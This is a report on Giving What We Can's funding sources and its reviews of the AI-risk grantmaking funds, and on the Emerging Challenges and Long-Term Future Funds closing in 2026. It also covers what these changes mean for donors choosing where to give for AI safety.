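The organisation aims for an average of 6x in 2026 and for at least 5x on extra activities such as pledge booths at conferences. Grilo objected that 5x is too high a bar, arguing that staff should keep a booth going until the last dollar spent raises only one dollar. Whitfield replied that the multiplier treats all "effective" charities as equal, so the figure looks too high to anyone who thinks some are much better than others. For example, a donor who values only half of the money raised would count 7x as roughly 3.5x.

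Grilo is right in principle, but 5x is a sensible target while the estimates are this uncertain. Spending is due to rise again in 2026, so that year's results should help. A multiplier well below 7x would suggest that the extra money achieved less, though some of the new pledges it pays for may not arrive until later years.

### Who pays for Giving What We Can

About half of Giving What We Can's funding in early 2025 came from Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was the organisation's only foundation funder at the time, and the rest of the money came from members and other individuals.

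Open Philanthropy recommended grants to Giving What We Can of $600,000 in November 2021, about $2.4 million in February 2023 and $785,000 in February 2024. Its *Giving What We Can — General Support (November 2024)* (2024) records another $2.2 million in November 2024. The four grants total about $5.9 million.

If Coefficient Giving withdrew, Giving What We Can would have to replace more than $1 million a year or cut its staff. It might also have to compete for the money with similar organisations that had lost the same funder, because Coefficient Giving is the largest single funder of charities that raise money for other charities. A withdrawal does not look likely soon. According to Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Coefficient Giving's budget for work on effective giving and careers rose from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.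 But a larger budget could make these organisations more dependent on Coefficient Giving, and the collapse of FTX showed how quickly a major donor can disappear. Relying on one grantmaker also gives the staff a reason not to criticise it.

### What a pledger adds beside very large donors

In 2021 and 2022 many people in effective altruism thought the movement had more money than it could spend well, a surplus that became known as the "funding overhang". Moskovitz and Tuna intended to give away most of their fortune, Sam Bankman-Fried was promising large sums from FTX, and few people had the experience to run new projects. If very large donors were going to fund every good project anyway, a pledger who gave $5,000 to one of them only saved those donors $5,000. Many people concluded that they could do more good by working for a charity than by donating to one.

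The collapse of FTX in November 2022 undid much of this reasoning, which depended on counting promised money as if charities already had it. Nonprofits had made plans around grants that never arrived, and the bankruptcy estate took back some of the grants that had been paid. Small donors became more useful again once the promised money was gone.

The overhang argument has returned because of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All seven of its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match them. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the co-founders' promises would be worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions.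 Where will it go?*. That is nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had filed to go public, which would make the shares easier to sell.

Three prominent people at Anthropic have also publicly taken the 10% Pledge: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and the philosopher Amanda Askell. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues have almost certainly done the same.

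Coefficient Giving is also spending faster. It first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in July. On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion for the following two years, including $2 billion for malaria. The total of $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 averages $1.5 billion a year, nearly 19 times the roughly $80 million that Giving What We Can's donors and pledgers record across all causes.

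The case against small donations is that each extra dollar does less good once someone has funded the best projects. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that this applies to Coefficient Giving's own money, but still expects GiveWell to find far more good projects than it can fund. Coefficient Giving has an interest in saying this because it wants other donors to join it, but the claim is plausible for malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024. The value of a pledger's donation depends on how much good the last grant does, however small the pledger's share of the total. If that grant does 20% less good per dollar than before, a $6,500 donation still does a great deal of good, as much as $5,200 did before.

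Expected wealth can also be a reason to give sooner. Suppose a charity will receive $2 million this year and $20 million next year. An extra $100,000 would raise its budget by 5% this year but by only 0.5% next year. Given now, the money could also pay for the staff and planning the charity needs in order to spend the larger sum well. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, made a similar argument about Anthropic's money in December 2025 and said he would probably take it into account in his own giving. Reid gives similar reasons for Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster. In global health, though, that decision weakens the case for other donors to give sooner, because it fills some of the funding gaps that made early donations valuable.

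The Anthropic money may also arrive late or fall short. The company's value could drop, and very rich people often give little at first. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he expects the staff to follow through eventually. Given the collapse of FTX, a charity would still be unwise to rely on the money.

Small donors can add the most where large donors have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

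Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and the people who work there. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from the large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees. People who own Anthropic shares are unlikely to fund groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI.

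Coefficient Giving could pay for some of this work, but it has said that AI safety needs more funders because it supplies so much of the money. Ordinary pledgers can be some of those funders. Most have no large stake in an AI company, and a hundred of them donating the average recorded amount would give a watchdog about $850,000 a year.

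## Choosing where to give: reviews of evaluators and funds for AI risk

Most of the money that pledgers record goes to global health and poverty. In 2020–2022, 65% of their donations went to improving human wellbeing, 7% to animal welfare and 11% to "creating a better future", which included AI safety. Giving What We Can could not assign the other 17% to a single area. Donors without a pledge gave 43% to human wellbeing, 13% to animal welfare and 15% to creating a better future. These figures cover only charities and funds that received more than $500,000, so they exclude gifts to small AI safety groups.

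Whitfield also sorted the recipients in his 2023–2024 evaluation by cause area. He excluded some of the biggest donors, and including just one of the excluded gifts, $10 million to a climate fund, would have greatly changed the results for people without a pledge. Giving What We Can now groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war under global catastrophic risks, so the share for AI alone is unknown.

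Donors can give to all these areas through Giving What We Can's donation platform. The organisation took over the platform from EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some programmes on the platform are recommended. Others are "supported", which means they work on an important problem and look reasonably promising from public information. Giving What We Can has listed 15 supported programmes in global health, 8 in animal welfare and 13 in global catastrophic risks.

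### How the reviews work

Giving What We Can bases its recommendations on the work of charity evaluators. Until 2023 it chose these evaluators by their reputation within effective altruism and by whether their stated approach fitted its donors' goals. Its research team then began reviewing the evaluators because, according to Giving What We Can, nobody else was independently checking their work.

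To choose which evaluators to review in 2023, the team surveyed 16 organisations that promote effective giving, looked at where its own donors gave, and settled on two evaluators in each of three areas. It sends each evaluator general questions and uses the answers to work out which points would decide whether to rely on that evaluator. For EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, one such point was whether the fund's grading of applications reflected how much good an extra dollar would do. The evaluator can comment on these points. The researchers then read private grant files and ask for more information until they can justify a decision.

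These investigations are short. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that each organisation took an average of about 10 researcher-days to evaluate, including planning and correspondence. The average had risen to about 20 in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*.

After a short review, Giving What We Can declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund, which aims for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports errors and poorly justified inputs in some of the fund's calculations, large enough that a grant might fall below that standard. The senior researcher who managed the fund had also just left. The reviewers could reach their verdict because the fund had put numbers on its grants and they could compare it with GiveWell's recommendations,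 whereas funds for AI risk offer far less to check.

### The 2023 reviews of two funds

The team reviewed two funds that support work on AI risk, and the funds made very different kinds of grants. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, mostly backed individuals and new projects. It paid $6,000 for a month's review of research on how AI models learn from examples in a prompt, and $62,150 for tests of debate as a way to supervise AI systems.

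The Emerging Challenges Fund belonged to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises wealthy donors. The fund favoured larger organisations whose work most donors could understand. In 2024 it gave $733,000 to six civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act and $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government.

The researchers thought the Long-Term Future Fund attracted strong applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and had plenty of room for more money. But they thought its managers wrote down too little of their reasoning and needed to improve the quality of what they wrote. The managers were also slow to answer applicants. The median reply took 29 days, and a few applicants waited much longer. The fund had grown too large for its staff, going from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023.

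Longview's process impressed Townsend (2023) more. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* describes a wide network of expert advisers and files that set out the case for and against a grant. Longview ranked possible grants against one another and funded the best. Other funders would have backed many of the fund's grants anyway, so a donation to the fund partly freed up money for Longview and its clients to spend elsewhere. Townsend therefore also looked at grants Longview had made outside the fund.

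Townsend examined one of the fund's grants in some depth. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, which consulted two independent specialists and made part of the money conditional on the first year's results. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but he could not judge most of the technical premises himself and had to trust Longview and its advisers. He could check the results of an older grant, made outside the fund, and found that the recipient had done at least as well as Longview had forecast.

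Other files were less thorough. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. In at least one case it barely discussed how much to give. Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, it had no fixed standard that a grant must reach. Townsend accepted, though, that Longview made few enough grants to compare them case by case.

He thought the Emerging Challenges Fund had the better process, but a better process does not necessarily produce better grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, so it recommended both and decided to divide its own new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. An even split was reasonable because Giving What We Can did not know which fund was better, but it does not show that the two were equally good.

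### Limits of the reviews

Townsend and his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had some grantmaking experience in this field but no deep expertise, and they brought in outside reviewers only at the end. They saw a limited number of the Emerging Challenges Fund's past grants in full, and Longview had removed sensitive details from some of those. Better access would not have resolved every question about the grants, because experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

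The conflicts of interest were serious. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public grant reports until partway through the review. Townsend admits that those reports left out the arguments against each grant, which Longview's private files nearly always included, and he blames Giving What We Can for much of the omission. He also credits the fund with a design that suited what Giving What We Can wanted for donors, but this is weak evidence because Giving What We Can had helped to design it. All three organisations also had the same legal parent at the time, Effective Ventures.

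A second review could have corrected some of this. Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme failed to win a recommendation in 2023, improved, and won one in 2024. The two AI risk funds never had a second review. Giving What We Can reviewed no catastrophic risk funds in 2024. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among the organisation's next priorities, but they announced their closure before it reviewed them again. By then, each had been recommended for almost three years on the basis of about two weeks' work.

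One donor complained that Giving What We Can presented these funds alongside GiveWell's as if it had comparable evidence for both. Townsend, who had left the organisation by then, replied that someone worried about AI might still want to give to the AI funds, even if the evaluation behind them was weaker. He also feared that warning labels would put donors off too much. His first point is right but does not answer the complaint, because donors can accept weaker evidence and still want to know that it is weaker. A sentence beside each recommendation would have been enough to tell them.

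### How much money went through the Risks and Resilience Fund

Giving What We Can created the Risks and Resilience Fund in November 2023 because donors often did not know how to choose between recommended funds in the same area. The amounts below come from Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, which lists every transfer.

| Transfers | Dollars | Pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds, early and mid-2024 | $212,037 | £82,689 | none |
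| October 2024 to July 2026 | $1,238,911 | £349,790 | €122,176 |
| Total | $1,450,948 | £432,479 | €122,176 |

At $1.33 to the pound and $1.16 to the euro, the total is about $2.2 million. Each of the two funds received exactly half of the money in every currency. The Long-Term Future Fund waited until December 2025 for much of that year's share while EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

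This averages a little under $900,000 a year, or about 1% of the donations that Giving What We Can's donors record. Some donors also gave directly to the two funds. The money mattered more to the Emerging Challenges Fund than to the Long-Term Future Fund. Half of $2.2 million is nearly a third of what the Emerging Challenges Fund had granted by the time it announced its closure, but only about 3% of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants since 2017.

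### Why both funds are closing

Longview Philanthropy says it decided to close its *Emerging Challenges Fund* because a public fund that covers several causes takes sustained attention, and it thinks it does more good by advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed since August 2022, and the fund had granted over $3.5 million. The fund accepted donations already in progress until 30 September 2026 and planned a final round of grants late in the year.

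The Long-Term Future Fund had a much longer record. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. Few other funders had supported AI safety when the fund began, but several now make many similar grants. Most of the managers made grants part-time, alongside other work in the field, and felt they had more valuable things to do with that time.

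Their outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, also found the fund's legal host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, restrictive. Some of the most promising grants went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these grants took the Centre extra time and exposed it to legal and reputational risk. He had begun to limit what he would consider funding.

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in the same month, under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds expects much new money to reach AI safety and thinks the field has too few organisations ready to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tests an idea for a new organisation. The fund's managers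 expect most grants to achieve little, but a few to achieve enough to justify funding the others.

Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the 2023 review does not apply to the fund because it has new managers and a different scope. The old managers renamed it from the Long-Term Future Fund because they thought that fund's record mainly reflected their own judgement. The strong applicants that impressed the reviewers may not apply to the renamed fund either, because the managers have moved nearly all open applications, where they had permission, to another funding scheme.

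The new fund seems likely to fix the faults the reviewers found. It has full-time staff, promises quick replies and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining selected grants. But it has not yet set a target for reply times, and it has the same legal parent that Parikh found restrictive. Giving What We Can is somewhat encouraged that the old managers gave the new fund about $1 million they could have used for their own grants. Their decision deserves only modest weight, because Parikh also advises the new fund.

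### What happens to a $1,000 donation

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to the Risks and Resilience Fund in September 2026. About $500 goes to the Emerging Challenges Fund for its final grants and about $500 to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's old managers will allocate up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, and the rest will go to the Transformative AI Fund. If that split applies evenly to every donation, the old managers direct up to $375 of the gift, and at least $125, about an eighth, goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can has not reviewed.

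Most of the old managers' share will go through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding scheme started by Oliver Habryka, one of those managers. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to back the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so the $375 joins a much larger pool.

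If the donor gave the same $1,000 in November, where it went would depend on new reviews. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight evaluators in 2026 and found only one available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can aimed to have the result of that fund's review by December 2026, but had apparently not published it by the start of the month. If the fund passes, it will probably receive part of the $1,000. Giving What We Can will hold the rest, or the full amount if the fund fails, until it finishes a wider set of reviews in early 2027. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part in the 2027 reviews.

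Waiting six months costs little by the usual measures, about $17 if money loses 3.5% of its value each year and about $50 if it loses 10%. The delay matters more if EA Funds is right that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether AI safety has enough organisations when the expected money arrives.

### What a donor can do now

Giving What We Can still calls the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want their money to follow the latest research on catastrophic risk. That claim depends mostly on research Giving What We Can has yet to do, because it currently recommends nothing else in the area. The fund suits a donor who has no strong view about which risk matters most and is happy for someone else to decide next year. It is less suitable for a donor concerned only with AI, because some of the money may go to nuclear policy. If no evaluator passes in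 2027, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose projects with advice from experts, which is the kind of specialist work they relied on others for in 2023.

A pledger could also wait until spring to decide, since the 10% Pledge allows members to catch up on missed donations. Waiting leaves every option open, including the Risks and Resilience Fund, but the donor has to remember to give and may lose tax relief for the current year.

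Donors who want to act sooner can choose a fund that Giving What We Can lists but has not reviewed. The Transformative AI Fund is the closest match for someone worried about AI. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund covers a wider range of dangers. Giving What We Can said in 2023 that it aimed to review that fund in 2024, but it has not yet done so. Longview's nuclear fund suits donors who think others neglect nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a related grant programme that awarded $5.4 million in its first round, from promising proposals totalling more than $68 million.

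Giving directly to an organisation gives the donor the most control and takes the most work. EA Funds argues that individuals tend to hear about groups with good publicity, which often need money least, while a fund sees thousands of applications. It accepts that a few well-connected donors can do better. Direct gifts also make sense for watchdogs that refuse money from AI companies, because outsiders can see their need more easily. Giving What We Can's educational material does not give donors enough information to choose between research projects. For example, its page on the Transformative AI Fund explains in a paragraph that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe through accidents, misuse or a rapid concentration of power.

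The Transformative AI Fund is probably the best of these options for someone who mainly wants to reduce AI risk and has no contacts in the field, provided its early grants look sensible. EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by its reports and has promised the first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Donors would lose almost nothing by waiting a few weeks to read it.
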